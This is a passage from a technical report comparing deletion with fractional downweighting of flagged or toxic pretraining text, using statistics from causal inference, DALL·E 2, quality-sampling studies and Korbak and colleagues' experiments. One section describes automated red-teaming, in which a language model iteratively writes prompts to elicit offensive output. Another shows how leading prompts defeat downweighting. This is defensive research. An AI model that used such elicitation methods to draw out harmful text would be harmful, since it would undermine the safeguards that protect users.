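Results can also depend heavily on an arbitrary cutoff. Li and colleagues used inverse-probability weights to estimate the gap in annual health spending between white and Hispanic adults, and got $512. The estimate fell to $446 when they dropped people with propensity scores outside 0.01–0.99, but rose to $1,247 with a range of 0.05–0.95 and $1,166 with 0.1–0.9. Overlap weights gave $1,292 without a cutoff. A simulation in *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) was less sensitive to the cutoff. The standard error was smallest when people with propensity scores below 0.025 or 0.05 were dropped, and only slightly larger with heavier trimming.

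More recent work tries to measure the bias that trimming adds. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) has the analyst mark the region where the groups overlap and state how smoothly the outcome varies with people's characteristics. If it varies smoothly, people inside the region provide some information about those outside it, and the method widens the uncertainty interval to account for what remains unknown. A language model trained without certain documents relies on a similar smoothness when it generalises from related text.

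### Trimmed means and Huber weights

Another branch of statistics deals with data that contain errors, which is closer to the problem of objectionable text. Suppose five measurements of the same object's length are 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60. Their mean is 20, far from most of them. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, giving 10.3. This is equivalent to hard removal, and it discards the harmless 9 along with the suspicious 60.

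Huber weights, named after the statistician Peter Huber, are graded. A measurement at a distance r from the estimate gets the weight

w(r) = min(1, k/|r|)

where k is a limit that the analyst chooses. With k = 2, the estimate for the five measurements is 10.5. The four ordinary values keep their full weight, and the 60 gets a weight of 0.04. If the 60 had been 1,000, its weight would have been 0.002 and the estimate would still have been 10.5. The weight falls in proportion to the distance, so no single measurement can pull the estimate by more than a fixed amount.

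A developer with calibrated scores could copy the rule as w(s) = min(1, k/s), where s is the probability that a document is harmful. With k = 0.1, a document with a score of 0.05 gets a weight of 1, one with 0.5 gets 0.2, and one with 0.9 gets 0.11. The expected amount of harmful text from any one document is then at most a tenth of a document.

In the linear model of benefit and damage, the best weight was always 0 or 1. Huber's graded weights are useful here because they guard against the worst case. If an unknown source has contaminated a fixed share of otherwise normally distributed data, they give the smallest possible worst-case variance in large samples. They therefore suit a developer who does not know how the flagged text differs from the rest. However, weapons instructions that are certain to be dangerous would keep a weight of 0.1, so they need a separate rule that deletes them.

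### Where the analogy fails

A statistician who caps a weight of 500 at 100 usually still wants the answer for the original population, and accepts some bias to make the estimate steadier. A developer who gives hateful posts a weight of 0.2 deliberately biases the corpus relative to the original web, because the model is not meant to match it. Formulas for the best cap therefore don't help the developer choose between 0.2 and 0.5. A cap such as √n would also have no effect, since all the developer's weights are at or below one.

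Crump and colleagues come closer to the developer's position because they also change the target. However, they do it to gain precision, not because they are particularly interested in the people who remain. They discard observations that carry little information about the comparison. Hateful posts may carry plenty of information, some of which the developer would prefer the model not to learn.

Copying a formula without considering its purpose can also give absurd results. Overlap weights are largest for people with a propensity score of 0.5. If a developer used the same formula, s(1 − s), with s as a document's harm score, the documents that the classifier was least sure about would get the most weight, and a plainly harmless document with a score of 0.01 would get almost none.

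### Effective sample size

Unequal weights waste some of the data, and a simple formula estimates how much. The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the effective sample size in 1965 as a measure of the precision lost to unequal weights, according to *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for researchers who study gravitational waves:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is the number of observations. If one observation has nearly all the weight, n_eff is close to 1. Take a corpus of 1,000 documents, of which a classifier flags 100:

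| Weight on flagged documents | Total weight | Flagged share of the total | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 5.3% | 976 |
| 0.2 | 920 | 2.2% | 936 |
| 0.1 | 910 | 1.1% | 919 |
| 0 | 900 | 0% | 900 |

A weight of 0.2 therefore reduces the effective sample by about 6%, compared with 10% for deletion. The difference is small because the filter flags little text. If it flagged 450 documents, as an aggressive quality filter might, the effective sample would be 550 documents with deletion and 721 with a weight of 0.2.

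Large weights reduce the effective sample size much more. If the developer instead raised the weight of 100 documents to 5, it would fall to 576. In a study of American children, *Association between asthma and juvenile idiopathic arthritis in children*, propensity weights reduced the effective sample to 27,691, or 16.3% of the original. Trimming raised it to 20.8% and capping the weights at 30 raised it to 19.7%. The estimated odds ratio changed little, from 2.10 to 2.22 with trimming and 2.18 with capping. Losses like these are common, which is why statisticians put so much work into controlling weights. With weights between zero and one, the effective sample size is never lower than it would be after deletion.

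Effective sample size is a crude measure, though. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, traced the derivation of the usual formula for importance sampling and found so many assumptions and approximations that they doubted it was even a reasonable approximation. The formula depends only on the weights, so it gives the same value whatever the researcher wants to estimate. A language model also learns many things at once from documents that differ greatly in value, yet by this measure an extra page of spam adds as much as an extra page of medical advice, and no document does harm. Effective sample size can therefore measure how much data a weighting scheme wastes, but not whether that data is worth keeping.

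The formula does show one advantage of small weights. Applied to the 100 flagged documents alone, it gives 100 for any equal weight above zero, because the common factor cancels. At a weight of 0.2, the model can still learn from the full variety of flagged text, though each document has less influence. This is true if the developer scales down the loss, but sampling the documents once with probability 0.2 would keep only about 20 of them.

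### Positivity, and why zero is different

Inverse-probability weighting works only if the probabilities are above zero, a condition statisticians call positivity or overlap. In a study of a medical treatment, every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving it and some chance of not receiving it. If doctors never treat people over 80, no weighting can make the treated group represent them, because the group includes nobody that age.

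The corresponding condition for a corpus is that every kind of text has some chance of staying in. Suppose a developer publishes a corpus that gives flagged documents a weight of 0.2, and records the weights. Another developer who wants to train a moderation model can multiply the flagged documents' weights by 5 to recover the original balance. Reweighting can't restore the flagged documents if the first developer deleted them. The first developer may still have the raw crawl, so the loss is permanent mainly for people who receive only the filtered corpus or the finished model.

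Undoing a weight may also reduce the effective sample size. If the first developer kept a random 20 of the 100 flagged documents, the second can give each of them a weight of 5. This returns the flagged share to 10%, but the effective sample size is 714 rather than 1,000, because each surviving document also represents four missing ones. The loss grows as the original weight shrinks. At a sampling rate of 0.001, positivity holds in theory, but a class of 100 documents will probably disappear altogether.

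Reversibility can also be a reason to leave dangerous material out entirely, even though positivity favours keeping a little of everything in the corpus. OpenAI explains in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* that it set its filters to catch nearly all bad images, even if that meant losing many good ones, because developers can always teach a model something new with further training but find it much harder to make a model forget. On that view, wrongly deleting data is easier to correct than wrongly keeping it, provided that someone still has the data.

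### How DALL·E 2 corrected a skewed filter

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. It first used classifiers to delete violent and sexual images. It tested these filters on an earlier image generator, GLIDE, by training one version on the full data and another on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material but fewer pictures of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

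The captions suggested the cause, because the filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

The remedy was a form of inverse-probability weighting. OpenAI illustrated it with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Doubling the loss on every dog picture restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to tell whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each, and set

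w(image) = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the example with cats and dogs, the formula gives cats a weight of 0.75 and dogs 1.5. These weights average one over the filtered data, so they are already stabilised.

OpenAI kept this second classifier weak, using a linear layer on top of a small image model, because a stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rule. If the filter removes 5% of all images, each remaining image is 1/0.95 times as common in the filtered data as in the unfiltered data. Under the formula, a perfect classifier would give all of these images the same weight, 0.95, and the imbalance would remain. A weak classifier recognises broad categories, such as pictures of women, in which the filter removed some images and left others. Positivity holds for the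 category even though it fails for the individual images the filter deleted, so the remaining images in the category can represent the deleted ones.

With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" both came within about 1% of their original values. When OpenAI trained its filtered model further with the new weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples. This is good evidence that reweighting can repair a skew that a filter introduced. But OpenAI called the word counts only a proxy for bias, and the weights could not remove the bias in the original data. The experiment also concerned images, and the flagged ones kept a weight of zero.

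The same method could help with a dialect that a word list flags too often. If a developer gives documents flagged by C4's list a weight of 0.2, documents in African American English have an average weight of 0.66. Dividing their weights by this average gives unflagged documents in the dialect a weight of 1.51 and flagged ones 0.30, so the dialect keeps its original share of the corpus. The model would still learn the dialect disproportionately from documents without any listed words, and mistakes by the dialect classifier would lead to mistakes in the correction.

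OpenAI later made the filters themselves less selective. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this gave the company more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. The change fits Lee and colleagues' advice to fix the source of the weights first. OpenAI had estimated that the DALL·E 2 filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and that most of those images did not violate its content policy.

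### What a weight does to the output

The target distribution also gives a rough prediction of how much harmful text a model will write. Let H stand for harmful text, ¬H for harmless text and c for a prompt, treated as the opening of a document. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the original corpus continues the prompt with harmful text are

p(H | c) / p(¬H | c) = [p(H) / p(¬H)] × [p(c | H) / p(c | ¬H)]

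The first factor is the prior odds, which depend on the share of harmful text in the corpus. The second is the likelihood ratio of the prompt, meaning how many times more often harmful documents begin this way than harmless ones do. If every harmful document has the same weight w and every harmless one has a weight of 1, weighting multiplies p(H) by w relative to p(¬H). It does not change p(c | H), because the relative frequencies among harmful documents stay the same. The new odds are therefore

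odds = w × prior odds × likelihood ratio

If 10% of the corpus is harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Converting the odds back to probabilities gives the share of harmful continuations for an ideal model:

| Likelihood ratio of the prompt | w = 1 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral) | 10% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 18% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 92% | 69% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% | 53% |

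A weight of 0.2 cuts harmful output on neutral prompts by nearly four fifths but barely reduces it on prompts that strongly suggest harmful text. To keep harmful output down to 1% on prompts with a ratio of 1,000, the weight would have to be about 1 in 11,000. A corpus with a million harmful documents would then contain the equivalent of 91, so downweighting would differ little from deletion in practice.

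An average over prompts can hide this. If 99% of prompts are neutral and 1% have a ratio of 1,000, a weight of 0.2 reduces harmful output from 10.9% to 3.1% overall. A developer who looked only at the average might conclude that the weight had solved most of the problem, but anyone who deliberately wrote a leading prompt would see almost no change.

Deletion has a similar weakness if the classifier misses some harmful text. At the 90% recall used in the earlier worked example, the average weight on harmful text is 0.1 with deletion and 0.28 when flagged text gets a weight of 0.2. If the missed documents resemble the other harmful ones, and we ignore the small loss of harmless text, the share of harmful output on a neutral prompt is 1.1% with deletion and 3.0% with downweighting. On a strongly leading prompt, with a ratio of 1,000, the shares are 92% and 97%. Deletion does better in both cases,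 but neither method protects an ideal model from the strongly leading prompt.

The same equation gives the best theoretical argument for downweighting harmful text rather than removing it. An ideal detector recognises a harmful passage by comparing p(c | H) with p(c | ¬H), and neither depends on w. A weight of 0.2 lowers the estimated probability of harm for every passage but leaves their order unchanged, so the detector only needs a new threshold. For example, a passage with a 50% probability of being harmful at full weight now has a probability of 17%. If w is zero, however, the model has no harmful examples from which to estimate p(c | H).

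Real training departs from this model in several ways. A network trained on a smaller amount of harmful text estimates p(c | H) less accurately, so it may recognise such text less well even though w cancels in theory. Classifiers also give different harmful documents different scores. If the weight falls exponentially with the score, as in some methods that train on rewards, the log odds shift in proportion to the score, and the mix of harmful text changes along with its total. Post-training can also change a chatbot's output far more than a factor of five in the prior odds would.

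## Putting weights into training, and the evidence from low-quality text

A training run processes text in batches. After each batch, it adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch fastest. A developer can downweight flagged documents by putting them in fewer batches or by scaling down their loss. Most published tests of graded weights give more weight to well-written or educational text, so they provide more evidence about low-quality pages than about hateful ones.

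### Sampling less often or scaling the loss

Let gᵢ be the gradient from document i, pᵢ the chance of drawing it from the original corpus, and w̄ the average weight. With loss scaling, the developer draws documents with probability pᵢ and multiplies each gradient by wᵢ/w̄. With sampling, the developer draws documents with probability pᵢwᵢ/w̄ and leaves the gradients alone. The expected gradient is the same either way:

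Σᵢ pᵢ (wᵢ/w̄) gᵢ

However, single draws scatter around this average by different amounts. The average squared size of a gradient is

loss scaling: Σᵢ pᵢ (wᵢ/w̄)² |gᵢ|²

sampling: Σᵢ pᵢ (wᵢ/w̄) |gᵢ|²

Suppose a classifier flags 10% of documents, which get a weight of 0.2 while the rest keep a weight of 1. The average weight is then 0.92. One option is to multiply each document's loss by its weight divided by this average, and another is to sample documents in proportion to their weights. If all gradients are equally large, the mean squared gradient is 6.8% larger with loss scaling than with sampling, so the steps are slightly noisier. If the flagged documents get a weight of 5 instead, it is 73% larger. Loss scaling then gives each flagged document a step more than three times the normal size, which can destabilise training, whereas sampling spreads the same influence over several ordinary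 steps.

Flagged text may produce unusually large gradients, for example because its slang is hard to predict. If flagged documents have weight w and all others have weight 1, scaling the loss is less noisy than sampling documents in proportion to their weights when the squared gradients of flagged documents average more than 1/w times those of the rest. At a weight of 0.2, this means gradients more than about 2.2 times as large.

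When weights are below one, loss scaling and sampling differ little in noise, so a developer can choose between them based on computation and variety. Loss scaling uses as much computation on a downweighted document as on any other. If 1% of a corpus the size of Beam's were flagged, processing all the flagged text would take 190 billion more tokens of computation than processing a random fifth of it, or 0.8% of the run. The model would then learn from every flagged document. If a quality filter flagged half the corpus, the extra computation would be 40% of the run, which helps to explain why quality pipelines rely on sampling. Weights on single tokens have to be applied through the loss, because deleting words from a page would garble it.

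Loss scaling also requires dividing by the average weight, w̄. Without this, plain gradient descent takes smaller steps, so a comparison with an unweighted run would mix the effect of the relative weights with the effect of the smaller steps. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, cancel most of the effect of a constant factor but keep the relative weights within a batch. The average should come from the whole corpus or from many batches. If a batch consists of one flagged document, dividing by the batch's own average gives 0.2/0.2 = 1, which removes the downweighting.

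Scaling the loss and changing the mixture can produce different models, even though their expected gradients agree. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. On the same text, they then doubled the weight of the mathematics loss relative to the knowledge loss, keeping the average weight at one. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 27.67% to 38.59%, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 31.40% to 32.27%. The same change also improved both scores for a 3:1 mixture. Over most of the range they tested, scaling the loss reached combinations of scores that changing the mixture did not.

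Their explanation is that a loss weight acts like a separate learning rate for each kind of text, while changing the mixture also changes how many examples go into each gradient estimate. This is evidence about loss weights in pretraining, but the researchers raised the weight of useful text and did not measure harmful output.

### How far repetition can go

If a developer samples some text less often but trains for the same number of tokens, it has to sample other text more often. Removing 1% of a corpus requires almost no repetition, but keeping only the best 10% requires ten passes over what remains, and the model learns less from later passes. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites work by Muennighoff and colleagues that found diminishing returns after about four passes.

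Small trial runs can hide this problem. A small model trains on fewer tokens, so it can fill its run with the best pages without repeating any. This makes a strict cut-off look better than it would at full size. Reflection AI avoided this in its trials for Beam by shrinking the available data in proportion to the length of each run, so that small models repeated each source about as often as the final model.

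### From the GPT-3 rule to QuRating

An early large-scale example of graded sampling comes from OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). A classifier scored each web page from 0 to 1 by how much it resembled text from trusted sources. OpenAI then drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9, which usually gives small values but occasionally large ones, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the score. In the version of the distribution that starts at zero, the chance of exceeding x is (1 + x)⁻⁹, so

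P(keep) = (2 − score)⁻⁹

The chance of keeping a page is 0.2% at a score of 0, 2.6% at 0.5, 42% at 0.9 and 100% at 1. If 900 of 1,000 pages score 0.1 and the other 100 score 0.9, the rule keeps about 3 of the first group and 42 of the second, which reduces the low-scoring share from 90% to about 6%. A cut-off at 0.5 would keep all 100 of the higher-scoring pages and none of the others. The rule therefore preserves a little variety but discards more than half of the pages that score 0.9.

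*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared graded sampling with a strict cut-off. GPT-3.5 judged pairs of texts on four qualities, and a smaller model trained on those judgements gave a rating s to every document in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. The researchers then selected 30 billion tokens by drawing documents without replacement, with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ is a temperature. At τ = 0, this selects only the highest-rated documents. At τ = 2, a document rated one standard deviation above another is about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen in each draw.

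They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each selection and measured its perplexity and its average score on ten tasks:

| Quality rated | Perplexity, cut-off | Perplexity, graded | Task score, cut-off | Task score, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 10.53 | 8.90 | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Facts and trivia | 10.56 | 8.91 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Educational value | 10.59 | 8.91 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
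| Required expertise | 11.54 | 8.93 | 43.9 | 46.0 |

A model trained on a random selection had a perplexity of 8.96 and a task score of 44.9. The perplexity results partly follow from the design, because the test text came from the same general corpus, which put any selection that differed much from it at a disadvantage. The task scores are a fairer test, and on these graded sampling beat the cut-off for three of the qualities and tied with it for educational value, the most useful one. For educational value, the cut-off did better on reading comprehension (54.7 against 53.3) and worse on common sense and world knowledge.

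Graded sampling also treated groups of people more evenly. Wettig and colleagues applied their ratings to web pages on which people describe themselves and found that a cut-off greatly widened the differences in how often pages about particular topics, occupations and regions were kept.

With enough data, sampling by the exponential rule, exp(s/τ), approximates pretraining on random text and then using reinforcement learning to push the model towards highly rated text. Here τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. A developer could replace s with the negative of a toxicity score to push the model away from toxic text in a similar way. As in this kind of post-training, a finite penalty on toxic text would still leave all of it with some probability.

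### Sampling curves in Olmo 3 and Beam

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used a steeper curve for the web text of an openly documented model. They divided pages into 24 topics and ranked those in each topic by quality, from x = 0 for the worst to x = 1 for the best. The number of times a page appears in training is

f(x) = 0 if x < 0.4

f(x) = C (x − 0.4)ᵖ exp(λ(x − 0.4)) if x ≥ 0.4

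For each topic they chose C, p and λ so that the curve never falls, supplies the planned number of tokens and repeats the best group of pages at most seven times on average. They then trained models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, imitating the amount of repetition in a run of 4.51 trillion tokens. The scores are bits per byte, a measure of prediction error on test questions, so lower is better:

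| Selection | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50%, 1.1 passes | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30%, 1.8 passes | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10%, 5.6 passes | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5%, 11.1 passes | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Graded curve | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

The graded curve outperformed every cut-off on all three measures, with a wide margin on code. But it also deletes the worst 40% of pages. None of the five runs gave those pages a small positive weight, so the experiment supports grading the pages a developer keeps but provides little evidence on whether to keep the worst ones.

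Reflection AI tested these two decisions separately for Beam. It sorted English web text into twenty quality tiers, kept the top few and sampled evenly from them. The best number of tiers rose from three in the smallest test runs to six in the largest. The final run would be much larger, so Reflection AI kept nine, or 45% of the tokens. It then tried several sampling curves within those nine tiers. The best one repeated the highest-quality text about twice, with an average of 1.5 passes. Even sampling would have needed about 10% more computation to reach the same loss.

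That gain is modest but probably real, since Reflection AI treats changes below 5% as noise. The company improved compute efficiency by 35% when it replaced a widely used open quality classifier with its own. Improving the quality scores therefore helped more than improving the weighting curve, which fits Lee, Lessler and Stuart's advice to improve the model behind the weights before adjusting the weights themselves.

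### Learning the weights from trial runs or from the loss

The rules above all assume that better text should appear more often, and fix the shape of the curve in advance. The Marin project, which develops open language models, estimates the weights from experiments instead. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team divided its corpus into 200 buckets by topic (40) and quality band (five). The team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the buckets, then fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the sampling weights. Low-quality text can keep a substantial weight if it helps in the trial runs. Held considers some of it useful because much of the text a model receives in use is messy.

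The team has about five runs for each of the 200 weights. That may be enough to estimate each bucket's average effect, but not to measure all 19,900 pairwise interactions between buckets. The regression also chooses weights by their effect on benchmark scores. A developer could add buckets of flagged text, but if no benchmark tests whether the model recognises abuse, the regression won't account for the value of posts that teach the model to do so.

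Other methods set weights during training from the model's own loss. According to *DataFlex* (2026), a framework for this kind of training, Sow and colleagues (2025) give larger weights to samples with higher loss and report faster convergence and better overall performance. Li, Zhang and colleagues do roughly the reverse for whole domains, weighting each in proportion to one over the square root of its loss. In a training run on 240 billion tokens of knowledge, mathematics and code, their rule improved scores on five benchmarks by an average of 7.84 points. Both rules may work, because a difficult page within a domain can be informative even if a domain with high loss is mostly noisy.

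Neither rule measures harm. A rule that favours high loss would tend to give more weight to a hateful post full of coded slang, which is hard to predict, than to fluent propaganda. A developer who wants to downweight toxic text would have to combine such a rule with a separate harm score.

### The case for cut-offs

*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) gives good evidence for strict filtering when text is scarce. In its German experiments, training for several passes on small, high-quality subsets consistently beat a single pass over larger, less filtered mixtures, across several model sizes and token budgets. The experiments compared strict filtering with looser filtering, not with graded sampling, so they show that it can be worth repeating good text, as the Olmo 3 and Beam curves do.

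*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends a looser cut-off. It concludes that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad data at scale, and that tiny "golden" subsets lack the diversity needed for pretraining. The Olmo 3 and Beam curves fit this advice, since both delete a large share of the web before grading the rest.

The best cut-off also depends on computing power. Mohri and colleagues took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes for many passes. With little computation, models trained on filtered text did better. Among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained on the unfiltered text eventually outperformed those trained on any of the five filtered versions. By extrapolation, training on a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on a standard filtered version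 at about 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ that they cite for frontier pretraining. Filters are therefore still worthwhile at present scales, but the best cut-off falls as models grow, as Reflection AI also found. Mohri and colleagues varied exposure by filtering and did not test fractional weights.

### Do large networks ignore weights?

Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), raised a serious objection to fractional weights. They trained neural networks with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights clearly affected the networks early in training, but the effect faded, and after enough passes over the data most of the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern for small networks and for a standard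 image dataset. If pretraining worked this way, giving hateful posts a weight of 0.2 would only delay the model in learning them.

When a network can fit every training example perfectly, the weighted loss Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ can reach zero, but only if every ℓᵢ is zero, whatever the positive weights are. The weights change how training reaches that solution, but the network must still fit every example. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that, in linear models, weights affect how quickly training converges when a boundary can separate the classes. However, the network doesn't have to fit an example whose weight is exactly zero.

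Pretraining seldom comes close to a perfect fit. Beam's training run went through its unique tokens 1.73 times on average, far fewer than it takes for weights to stop mattering. Even an ideal model cannot predict every next word with certainty, so its loss on new text cannot reach zero. If harmless and hateful documents share an opening but continue differently, a model that cannot tell them apart must divide its probability between the continuations, and the documents' weights determine the shares. More training does not remove this effect unless the model memorises individual documents.

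Experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they doubled training from 120 to 240 billion tokens, their weighted model's advantage on GSM8K grew from 14.79 to 17.06 points. Weights therefore still mattered at the end of a fairly long run, although final pretraining runs are about a hundred times longer.

The objection still applies to text that a developer repeats many times. A document with a weight of 0.2 that appears in 20 passes contributes roughly as much in total as a full-weight document that appears in four, and a large model may memorise it. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restores some of the effect of weights, but the effect of a weight of 0.2 then depends partly on the strength of that penalty, an unrelated setting. Developers who use fractional weights should therefore count the passes over flagged text,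 especially in later training stages that reuse small datasets.

### Why results on quality may not carry over to toxicity

The quality experiments measure success by benchmark scores or by loss on ordinary text, neither of which penalises a model for writing insults. Training on more hateful posts could even reduce the loss on a general sample of the web, which also contains such posts, while making the model generate more harmful text. Better compute efficiency therefore cannot show that a given weight on toxic text is safe.

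Mohri and colleagues added pages of random letters or shuffled words to their corpus. Larger models, trained for long enough, largely overcame the damage and even benefited from most of the shuffled additions. The researchers expect false text to do more harm than garbled text, since a model trained on many statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital. Toxic text fits neither category well. It is usually fluent, so a larger model can learn to imitate it better, and developers rarely object to an insult because it is factually wrong.

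One of their results probably does apply to toxic text. The model trained with shuffled pages was better at predicting whole documents, but not their first tokens, where it had no context to show whether a page was shuffled. A model can use context to distinguish kinds of text, but without context its predictions reflect each kind's share of the corpus. This fits the earlier prediction from Bayes' rule that downweighting toxic text helps most on neutral prompts.

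Developers also cannot rely on their quality scores to identify objectionable text, because quality and toxicity are only weakly related. Reflection AI's test set of hard cases for its quality classifier included well-written documents on taboo subjects. On that set, one popular open classifier had an AUC of 0.52 at telling good documents from bad, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Small weights are also riskier for some harmful text than for spam. The GPT-3 rule keeps about one in 512 of the pages with the lowest score. If a developer applied it to a harm score and 10,000 pages of weapons instructions scored at the bottom, about 20 would stay in the training data, each at full weight. That many detailed protocols might affect a large model, even though the same number of spam pages would not.

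## Keeping flagged text without teaching the model to imitate it

A fractional weight reduces everything a model learns from flagged text, including how to recognise it and how to write it. Other methods keep the text in training and try to separate the two abilities. Korbak, Shi and colleagues made the closest direct comparison of these methods with hard removal and soft downweighting in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained small models (124 million parameters each) on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile corpus. They scored every sentence with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and gave each one a reward R equal to minus its probability of being toxic, so R is near 0 for a harmless sentence and near −1 for a plainly toxic one.

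### Five alternatives to standard training

Korbak and colleagues compared standard training with five other objectives. In the table, ℓ is the ordinary loss on a sentence, and pₜ is the probability the model assigns to the actual token at position t.

| Method | What a sentence contributes to the loss |
|---|---|
| Filtering | ℓ if the document's average reward is above a threshold, otherwise nothing |
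| Reward-weighted regression | exp(R/β) × ℓ |
| Advantage-weighted regression | exp((R − V)/β) × ℓ, where V is the model's own estimate of R |
| Unlikelihood training | ℓ if R is above a threshold, otherwise −α Σₜ log(1 − pₜ) |
| Conditional training | ℓ, with a "good" or "bad" marker in front of the sentence |

Filtering removes flagged text, and the two kinds of regression downweight it. Unlikelihood training penalises the model for predicting toxic sentences. Conditional training teaches the model to write toxic and non-toxic sentences, each after its own marker, and the developer then puts the "good" marker in front of every prompt.

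In the comments on *Pretraining language models with human preferences*, a post summarising the work on the forum LessWrong, the researchers explained that the filter kept only the best 25% of documents and that the model made about four passes over them. Most of what the filter deleted was therefore not toxic in any ordinary sense. The researchers put the "good" marker on only about the safest 5% of sentences.

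The parameter β controls how strongly the weights depend on the reward. This table gives the weight of a sentence relative to one with a reward of 0:

| β | R = −0.1 | R = −0.5 | R = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

At β = 10, training is almost unchanged. At β = 0.1, plainly toxic sentences almost disappear from the loss, although they still serve as context for the sentences that follow. But a sentence with only a 10% probability of being toxic also loses nearly two thirds of its weight. Setting β to about 0.62 gives plainly toxic sentences a weight of 0.2.

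Advantage weighting weights each sentence by how its reward compares with V, the reward the model predicted. Suppose a forum thread is so hostile that the model predicts a reward of −0.8 for the next reply. With β = 1, a toxic reply with a reward of −1 gets a weight of exp(−0.2) = 0.82, and a polite one with a reward of 0 gets exp(0.8) = 2.2. The toxic reply still has 0.37 times the weight of the polite one, as it would under reward weighting. If V depends only on the preceding text, subtracting it scales the weights of all possible continuations equally, so both methods have the same ideal model. In practice they emphasise different examples, and advantage weighting also trains the model to predict how toxic a sentence will be. That might help the model recognise toxic text, but Korbak and colleagues did not test whether any of their models could do so.

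### Soft weighting against filtering

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 unprompted samples from each model and scored them with Detoxify. Average toxicity was 0.0141 for the standard model and 0.0011 for conditional training, about 13 times lower, with filtering second. The two methods that downweight toxic text instead of removing it improved only slightly on standard training and did clearly worse than filtering.

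The methods ranked similarly when another language model wrote prompts meant to draw out offensive text. It wrote new prompts in each of ten rounds, using the most successful earlier ones as examples. The weighted models did better than the standard model against these prompts, but worse than the models trained with filtering or markers. Unlikelihood training was the most robust by a wide margin. The most effective prompt against the standard model drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood training. Every method's scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

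To measure general ability, the researchers fine-tuned each model on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. They also repeated the whole experiment with a different aim, to stop models from revealing personal data:

| Method | GLUE, toxicity runs | Batch size, toxicity runs | GLUE, personal-data runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 64 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 64 | 72.5 |
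| Filtering | 71.0 | 64 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | 68.8 | 64 | 72.9 |
| Advantage weighting | 66.0 | 1,024 | 72.7 |
| Reward weighting | 58.2 | 1,024 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so models trained with reward weighting for toxicity seem to have lost most of the benefit of pretraining. Batch size is a more plausible explanation than the weights. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with batches 16 times as large had a sixteenth as many updates. The weights are unlikely to be the main cause because they were mild. The researchers set β to 1 in these runs, so even the most toxic sentence kept 37% of its weight, and most sentences kept nearly all of theirs. In the personal-data runs, every method used a batch size of 64, and the weighted models scored about as well as the standard one. But those runs also used mild weights, so they do not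 show how strong weights would affect scores.

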